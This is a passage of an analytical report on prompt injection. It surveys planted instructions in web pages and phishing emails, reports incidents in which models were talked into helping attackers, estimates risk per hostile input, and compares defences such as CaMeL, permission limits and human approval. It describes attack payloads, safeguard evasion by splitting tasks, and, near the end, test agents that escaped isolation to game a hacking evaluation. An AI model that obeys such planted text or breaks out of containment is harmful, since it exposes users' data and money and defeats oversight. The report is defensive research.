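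The variety of affected products still suggests that the problem is widespread. The Hacker News lists other prompt injection flaws in products including Claude Cowork, Notion AI, Slack AI and Google's Antigravity. These products come from different companies, so one developer's mistake can't explain all the flaws. But the list doesn't show what share of AI products have such a flaw, or how likely an attacker is to find one in a particular product.

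A fix also doesn't show how many people already knew about the flaw. Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak about four months after Aim Labs reported it. Anyone else who found the flaw before then could have sent the same email to many companies.

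## Attacks recorded in real use

Criminals have begun to plant instructions for AI systems in web pages and emails, and spies and thieves have manipulated AI models into helping them break into networks. Confirmed victims of planted instructions are still rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put their number at only a handful in May 2026. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no reason to understate the number.

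### Hidden instructions on the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a broad search of the public web for prompt injections. The search covered several versions of Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion mostly static pages each month. A program first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the text by its intent and by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

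Most of the initial matches were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts that quoted injections to explain them. Many of the real injections were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others promoted the website's business or were meant to keep AI systems away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files of anyone whose assistant followed the instructions. Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work. Most of the authors seemed to be individuals experimenting or joking.

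Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't say how many pages fell into each category. The archive's monthly versions also differ in size, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for this, so a larger version could account for part of the rise.

The search method may also understate attackers' skill, because it easily finds people who copy famous phrases, which better attackers would avoid. Ye and colleagues found that forged text works best when it sounds like the user. Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon wording, and the archive leaves out most social media.

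Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for similar phrases. One contains instructions for the AI system to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another to delete what looks like a backup folder. But a third contains instructions to write a poem about corn, and a fourth to repeat the word "cows" throughout the summary. A page with a request for a secret key also has an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the hacking-contest term for the secret players have to find, so the page may have been part of a puzzle.

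Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites points to organised tooling rather than isolated experiments. But people copying each other's jokes would also produce similar wording, and the most elaborate of the ten cases is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label is meant to fool anyone who inspects the page, but it may be accurate. He also writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but he doesn't name any AI system that carried one out.

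Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases from its monitoring data. Four were attempts to make an agent spend money, through a subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. The page with the $5,000 transfer is also one of Sewani's ten, so adding the two lists would count it twice.

Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent). Unit 42 rates attempts to destroy data "critical", but it bases its ratings on the attacker's intent because it had little information about which attacks worked. A page containing the instruction "delete your database" is therefore rated critical even if no AI system has ever read it.

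The most determined attempt was a scam advertisement for military glasses, which contained 24 injected prompts, hidden in different ways, meant to make an AI ad checker approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. About three-quarters of the pages it found had only one injected prompt.

An attacker who puts 24 prompts on one page gets some of the benefit of retrying while delivering only one input. If each prompt had an independent 2 percent chance of working, at least one would work 38 percent of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because if one of these prompts fails on a model, the others are likely to fail too. The extra prompts help most when a filter removes some of them.

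None of these surveys records how many AI systems read the pages. Each reading by an agent counts as an attempt, so a single page could account for 10,000 attempts or none. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by Zscaler, that pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service.

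### Phishing emails that also address the assistant

Outsiders can't search private inboxes, so evidence of email attacks comes mainly from companies that filter email. On 7 October 2026 one of them, Barracuda, described a phishing campaign whose emails targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters. It had a password-protected attachment that would lead to malware or stolen login details. Hidden instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox.

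Someone who overlooked the email might open it after reading the assistant's summary, which gives the attacker a second chance. But the person still has to act, so this attack is weaker than EchoLeak, where Copilot could leak data without the victim opening anything. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't mention any assistant that followed the attacker's instructions. Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary, so that an employee would change a supplier's payment details and wire money to the attacker.

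Some much larger figures for hidden text in emails do not measure prompt injection. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) covers another Barracuda finding, in which senders added hidden harmless text to confuse email filters. The text contains no instructions for an assistant. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* criticizes the security market for now calling almost any hidden character "prompt injection". Mimecast itself cites Google's 32 percent as evidence that injections in emails and web content are growing fast, although Google searched only web pages.

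### Planted instructions that worked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a confirmed loss of credentials at an AI company. A Russian-speaking criminal group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms before it turned to AI companies. The company that lost the credentials ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. The group injected instructions that caused the sandbox to reveal the credentials stored there, including the company's keys for several providers' AI models.

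The group then used the stolen keys to run its attacks on the company and on unrelated targets, so the company was probably paying for these attacks, including those on itself. The group later attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days from the same infrastructure. It reused one approach that had worked, with small changes for each target. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says every route it tried failed.

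Anthropic doesn't report how many injections failed before one worked, or how many of the thirty companies lost anything. It says only that the later attacks used "similar techniques", so some may not have involved planted instructions. On average, the group attacked a new company about every three hours, which suggests most of the preparation was already done.

Anthropic saw several other attackers use prompt injection in a similar way to steal keys from companies that build services on other developers' models. Anthropic was well placed to notice these thefts because thieves may use a stolen key to run Claude, but its records might not reveal an injection that made an email assistant leak a customer's file.

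### Talking a model into espionage

Users who misuse a model directly leave more evidence, because the developer can read what they typed. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, using Claude Code to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

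The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. Rehberger later exploited a similar weakness in Claude Code's auto mode, using individually reasonable steps that were harmful in combination.

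At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. Most were presumably the hacking work itself, sent after Claude had accepted the cover story, so the group didn't necessarily need thousands of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The campaign used thousands of adversarial inputs if every disguised task counts as one, but possibly only one if just the cover story counts. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused or how many other stories the group tried first.

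Anthropic didn't detect the group at first, but eventually noticed it because the attack was sustained. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. A group that wanted only a few answers might have escaped notice. Claude's cooperation was also less useful than it looked, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A test that checked only whether Claude complied would have counted those replies as successful attacks.

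Anthropic's 2026 report gives similar figures for other groups:

| Group | Purpose | Recorded activity | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Espionage | Thousands of requests at peak | About 30 | A handful |
| GTG-10007 | Espionage | More than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month | About 50 | At least 3 |
| GTG-50029 | Political hacking | One month on stolen keys | 42 | At least 14 |
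| GTG-50020, later campaign | Access to an unreleased model | About four days | About 30 | Not reported |

The last column shows how successfully the groups hacked other organisations with an AI model's help. GTG-50029, a single person, got into a third of its targets, but this doesn't measure how often Claude refused to help.

Anthropic describes how a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic responded to two of Claude's objections. He asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources, which seems to have been less than he wanted. Claude also objected to the political slant of a system for scoring his staff. In that case one rewording was enough: he relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the system.

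The closest figure to a session count also comes from propaganda operations, some of which reused files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. As with a universal jailbreak, the operators could prepare the instructions once and use them many times.

### Missing successes and missing failures

Calculating a success rate requires a record of both successful and failed attacks. If an assistant leaks a file and then answers normally, its user sees nothing to report. Entrants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena concealed attacks in this way thousands of times. Failed attacks are just as easy to miss, because an agent that ignores a hostile page finishes its task as usual.

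AI developers have the best records of these attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. For accounts like these, a developer could in principle count the refusals before the first harmful answer and publish that count, even as a range. None of the cases above provides this information.

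Such a count would still cover only the people Anthropic caught. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no logs with its developer. An account also may not correspond to one person. GTG-50029 switched between stolen keys so that its requests blended with those of the keys' owners, and another group used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so the people behind them were probably more capable and persistent than most.

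Because so much is missing from the record, the number of known victims is a poor guide to the real number. If agents read hostile instructions 1,000 times, obey 1 percent of the time, and half of the ten victims notice, five cases become known. If agents read them 100,000 times and obey at the same rate, but only one in 200 of the 1,000 victims notices, five cases still become known.

### Why so few victims are known

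The field cases support the tests' findings that planted instructions can make a working system reveal valuable secrets and that an attacker can quickly reuse a successful method elsewhere. But the tests also suggest there should be many more victims. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded in about a third of cases across 21 models, but a year of reports from security companies includes only a few confirmed losses.

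One reason is probably that most planted instructions are poor attacks. In CAISI's early test, attacks that experts had written for the particular model worked far more often than AgentDojo's stock attacks. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. (Some of those relied on flaws that developers had since fixed, so copying them might have gained an attacker little.)

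Testers also usually give the agent the tools and permissions that the attack needs, which a real attacker can't count on. For example, an instruction on a web page to send $5,000 fails unless an agent with access to a payment account reads the page. Google notes that even hijacked AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. It expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

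Criminals also have easier options than attacking AI systems. The hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report mostly got in through familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. Someone who already has a working password has little reason to attack an email assistant hundreds of times.

The remaining possibility is that many attacks succeed and nobody finds out, which is more plausible for data theft than for payments. A $5,000 payment appears on a bank statement, so if web pages often tricked agents into sending money, many people would probably have complained by now, even if some blamed ordinary fraud. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice. The shortage of known victims is therefore reasonable evidence that payment attacks rarely work at present, but much weaker evidence that data theft rarely works.

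## What the counts mean for risk from the first interaction

Suppose a million people each have an AI assistant that reads their email, and each assistant reads one hostile email. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.2 percent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. At that rate, 2,000 assistants would carry out the attacker's instructions after just one adversarial input each.

To expect fewer than one breach, the developer would need an attack success rate below one in a million. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach is still 63 percent. Lowering that chance to 5 percent requires a rate of about one in 20 million.

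By the rule of three, a tester would need about three million representative trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Willison reports that Irarrázaval's email contest used $500 worth of tokens for about 6,000 emails, so three million would cost about $250,000, which is manageable. Making the trials representative is much harder, because they would have to resemble emails that attackers haven't written yet.

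The 0.2 percent figure is uncertain because it probably comes from only about two successes. The true rate could be from 0.02 to 0.6 percent, which would mean roughly 200 to 6,400 breaches.

The same rate poses much less risk to a small company. If it has 20 assistants and each reads one such email, the chance of any breach is about 4 percent. An attacker who doesn't care which assistant is breached would need to email 500 people on average to succeed once. Each person would receive only one email, so a limit on repeated attempts against one assistant would never take effect.

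### Strong test attacks and shared models

For most attackers, 2,000 breaches is too high an estimate, because testers choose attacks for their strength. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated test of whether a hostile email can make an assistant send out private details from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. Google makes these attacks as strong as it can, since weak ones reveal little about the system. Two of its three methods use the probability that each draft will succeed against the target, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. The automated attacker OpenAI uses on its Atlas browser has a similar advantage, because it tries drafts on a simulator and reads the agent's hidden reasoning before committing to a final version.

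Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports an attack success rate of about 1 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, for an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic still calls this a meaningful risk. Even if ordinary attackers succeeded only one-tenth as often, a million encounters with hostile pages would produce about 1,000 breaches.

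The estimate of 2,000 also treats the million assistants as independent, but they run the same model behind the same filters. At one extreme, every email has an independent 0.2 percent chance of working on each assistant, and the number of breaches will very likely be between 1,900 and 2,100. At the other extreme, one draft in 500 works on every assistant and the rest work on none. Sending one randomly chosen draft to every assistant would then cause either a million breaches or none, although the average would still be 2,000.

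Preparation doesn't help an attacker in the lottery case, because a draft that worked once is no more likely to work again than any other. In the all-or-nothing case, an attacker can try about 500 drafts on their own account, find one that works and send it to everybody. Real systems seem far from the lottery case. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again.

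One email is still unlikely to hijack a million assistants, since people connect different accounts to their assistants and grant different permissions. But if a tested email works half the time on assistants with the necessary permissions, and one assistant in ten has them, the email would hijack 50,000 assistants, 25 times the original estimate.

Sharing a model also makes large tests less informative. If three million trials consist of 1,000 attacks run 3,000 times each, they are strong evidence about those 1,000 attacks but weak evidence about a new one. But sharing a model also makes repairs faster. After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks on Atlas, the company retrained the agent and sent the new version to all its users.

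### Why the first hostile input can be enough

Zscaler concluded from its scans that risk is present from the first interaction. A better argument, which doesn't depend on scan results, is that an attacker can make their failed attempts elsewhere, the finished attack can work on a system that has never received it, and one success can do irreversible damage. If all of this is true, a system can fail seriously on the first hostile input it receives, before its owner has had any earlier attempts to notice.

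An attacker can easily prepare an attack elsewhere when the target is a product that anyone can buy. A company's private system is harder to prepare for because the attacker has to guess which tools and instructions it has. But a good description of the system can be enough. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of OpenAI's vending-machine agent before it successfully attacked the real one.

Whether the attack works on the victim depends on where the attacker developed it. Two accounts on the same product are nearly identical targets. Transfer between different models varies widely. In the Arena, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, but attacks that had broken a weaker open model never worked on Opus 4.5. Some Arena attacks also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which the entrants had never attacked.

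Whether a successful attack can be reversed depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that companies cannot always undo the disclosure of sensitive data, and that payments and changes to live systems can also be hard to reverse. In a demonstration on Atlas, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive, which the user could explain afterwards but not undo.

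The argument shows that failure on the first hostile input is possible, but not how likely it is. A rough estimate of the risk per message is the chance that the message is a prepared attack, times the chance that the attack works, times the chance that the assistant can do something irreversible. If these were 1 in 100,000, 50 percent and 10 percent, one message in two million would cause serious harm. A million assistants that each read 20 messages a day would then cause about ten such failures a day. The 1 in 100,000 figure is a guess, because the surveys of hostile web pages and emails don't measure how often assistants read them.

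### Low rates, safeguards and few known losses

Measured success rates are now very low for the best models, even for attacks that testers chose because they worked on several models. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that 99 percent is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the 1 percent that gets through. This is right about attackers who can search and test, but it overstates the danger from someone who copies a well-known injection onto a web page and never checks whether it works. Against that person, a reduction from 50 percent to 0.2 percent is a large improvement.

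Safeguards around the model can lower the rate further, to zero in one of Anthropic's browser tests. But if an attacker practises on the same product, the finished attack has already got past its safeguards. A company can make this harder by adding a check that outsiders can't practise on, so that the attacker has to make at least some attempts where the company can see them.

The shortage of confirmed victims is a harder objection to answer. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* includes a concession made to The Economist in September 2025 that "we’ve not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". Confirmed losses were still rare in 2026.

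David C fears a wave of breaches as companies build AI into most of their applications, similar to the one caused by SQL injection. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected them. One precedent is weak support for a forecast, but it shows that a technology can have few security problems in its first decade and serious ones later. The small number of known losses is therefore better evidence that the risk is low today than that it will stay low.

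### Which number each defence changes

This table shows five simple defences applied to the million assistants. Each assistant again reads one email, which has an independent 0.2 percent chance of success. The attacker wants the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address.

| Defence | Assistants hijacked | Assistants that forward the messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
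| A filter blocks four out of five attacks that would have worked | 400 | 400 |
| Each assistant blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The provider recognises the email after 10,000 deliveries and blocks it everywhere | 20 | 20 |
| The user has to approve emails to new addresses and catches 13.6 percent of the bad ones | 2,000 | 1,728 |
| The assistant can't email new addresses | 2,000 | 0 |

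The filter is about as good per attempt as Anthropic's probes were for Sonnet 4.6 in coding. The 13.6 percent is the share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Neither figure comes from a test on email, so the table only illustrates how the defences differ.

### Training and filters lower the chance per attempt

During training, Anthropic exposes Claude to prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Anthropic also scans outside content with classifiers. OpenAI trains new versions of its browser agent on the attacks that currently succeed. These methods probably explain much of the fall in success rates, and they protect users from the first adversarial input as well as later ones.

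OpenAI considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compares to scams aimed at people. It plans to find attacks before criminals do and to keep making them harder to carry out.

David C reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing privileges they don't have themselves. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can do. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad place to use a language model. OpenAI is more optimistic about improving the model, but it also advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account.

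Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide an injection in a puzzle that a small filter can't solve but the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model would avoid this, but it would slow every request and use more tokens. Strict filters also interrupt legitimate work, as PIGuard did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Blocking known phrases takes little time or computing power, but David C warns against relying on it because attackers can reword an injection in endless ways.

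### Limits, bans and monitoring act on repetition

A limit on attempts works best when the attacker has to practise on the system that enforces it. If each attempt independently has a 0.2 percent chance of success, an attacker who gets ten attempts before a ban has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 86 percent for one who gets 1,000. If the attacker has already found a working email elsewhere, the limit doesn't help, because the first email succeeds.

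Monitoring can still help the other recipients. A provider that sees the same email arriving in thousands of inboxes can block it before most assistants read it, as in the table. This depends on noticing the email early and on the copies being similar, but an attacker could use a language model to write a different version for each recipient.

David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. For an email assistant, such a log would contain much of the user's private correspondence, which the company would also have to protect.

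### Limited permissions reduce the loss

In its guide for companies, OpenAI suggests asking what the most serious thing is that an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. This may be a misleading draft if the agent can only draft emails, or the loss of the whole inbox if it can send them. This measure doesn't depend on how many attempts the attacker made.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

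- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. The rule is based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers changes that don't send data anywhere, such as deleting a file.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or require approval before it emails anyone new. Each option stops the attack by removing something the user probably wanted. An assistant that reads only trusted senders' messages can't answer a new customer, and one without access to the inbox is of little use for email.

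Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples rather than measurements. It acknowledges that the rule suits some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody to approve their actions. An agent can sometimes switch from one permitted combination to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

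David C describes an even simpler rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger can't open a company's files, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. According to The Record, a news site, the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

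Running an agent in a sandbox can also contain the damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs its own configuration. The people who set it up may be tempted to grant broad access to save time.

### CaMeL separates outside content from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) requires that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes general-purpose agents built on current language models as unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommends agents that do less.

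CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tries to meet such a standard while keeping the agent fairly flexible. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and document name, fetches the document and sends it.
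2. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the two details. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks it against a security policy. If the address came from an untrusted source, the system can block the email or ask the user.

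Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. The split alone leaves a gap, because hostile text in the notes could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The last two steps are meant to close that gap.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL on systems in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to several specialised agents. It adapts AgentDojo to these systems and reports 949 attacks on each model, run without any security policies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

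| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, the remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another, and the second agent treated that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and outside data through separate channels.

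Zero successes in 949 attacks are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent, twice the rate in the email example. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence, because if no outside text can reach the privileged models, rewording the attack won't add a new action to the plan, however often the attacker tries. Outside text can still influence which of the planned actions the agent takes and what data it uses, so CaMeL also needs security policies.

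The protection makes agents less capable. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One reason for the drop is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing the material it is planning for. The smaller drop for the strongest models suggests that better models will lose less.

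Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as without them. Some injections succeeded when the checks were off.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent, with a mathematical proof that it tracks information correctly. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Separating content from instructions can't fully prevent such attacks, because the user has told the agent to follow the document.

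Even a firm security boundary can leak a little information with each attempt. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary program that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry could reveal one bit of it. At that rate, 128 retries would reveal a 128-bit key. The weakness is in the design of the system around the model, and a developer could limit it by restricting retries.

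### Human confirmation works best when it is rare

An agent that asks the user can still do anything the user approves, so asking seems to avoid these losses of ability. But people can get into the habit of approving everything, as Anthropic warns about Claude Code. The website Hyrax reports that testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier didn't get worse over time.

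Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may pay more attention to one plan than to a long series of commands, though many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. If attention explains the rejection rate, a company would do better to ask for approval once, before a payment or an email to a new address, than before every small step.

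Approval also comes too late for some kinds of harm. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts an email. A person can stop the email, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them through another permitted route.

### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also cause a serious failure without receiving an adversarial input. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Agents in a hacking test are a poor guide to how an email assistant will behave,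 but the breach was real, and a filter for hostile text would not have caught it because there were no hostile inputs. Isolation failed in this case, but when isolation and limited permissions work, they can reduce the harm from both attacks and failures like this one.
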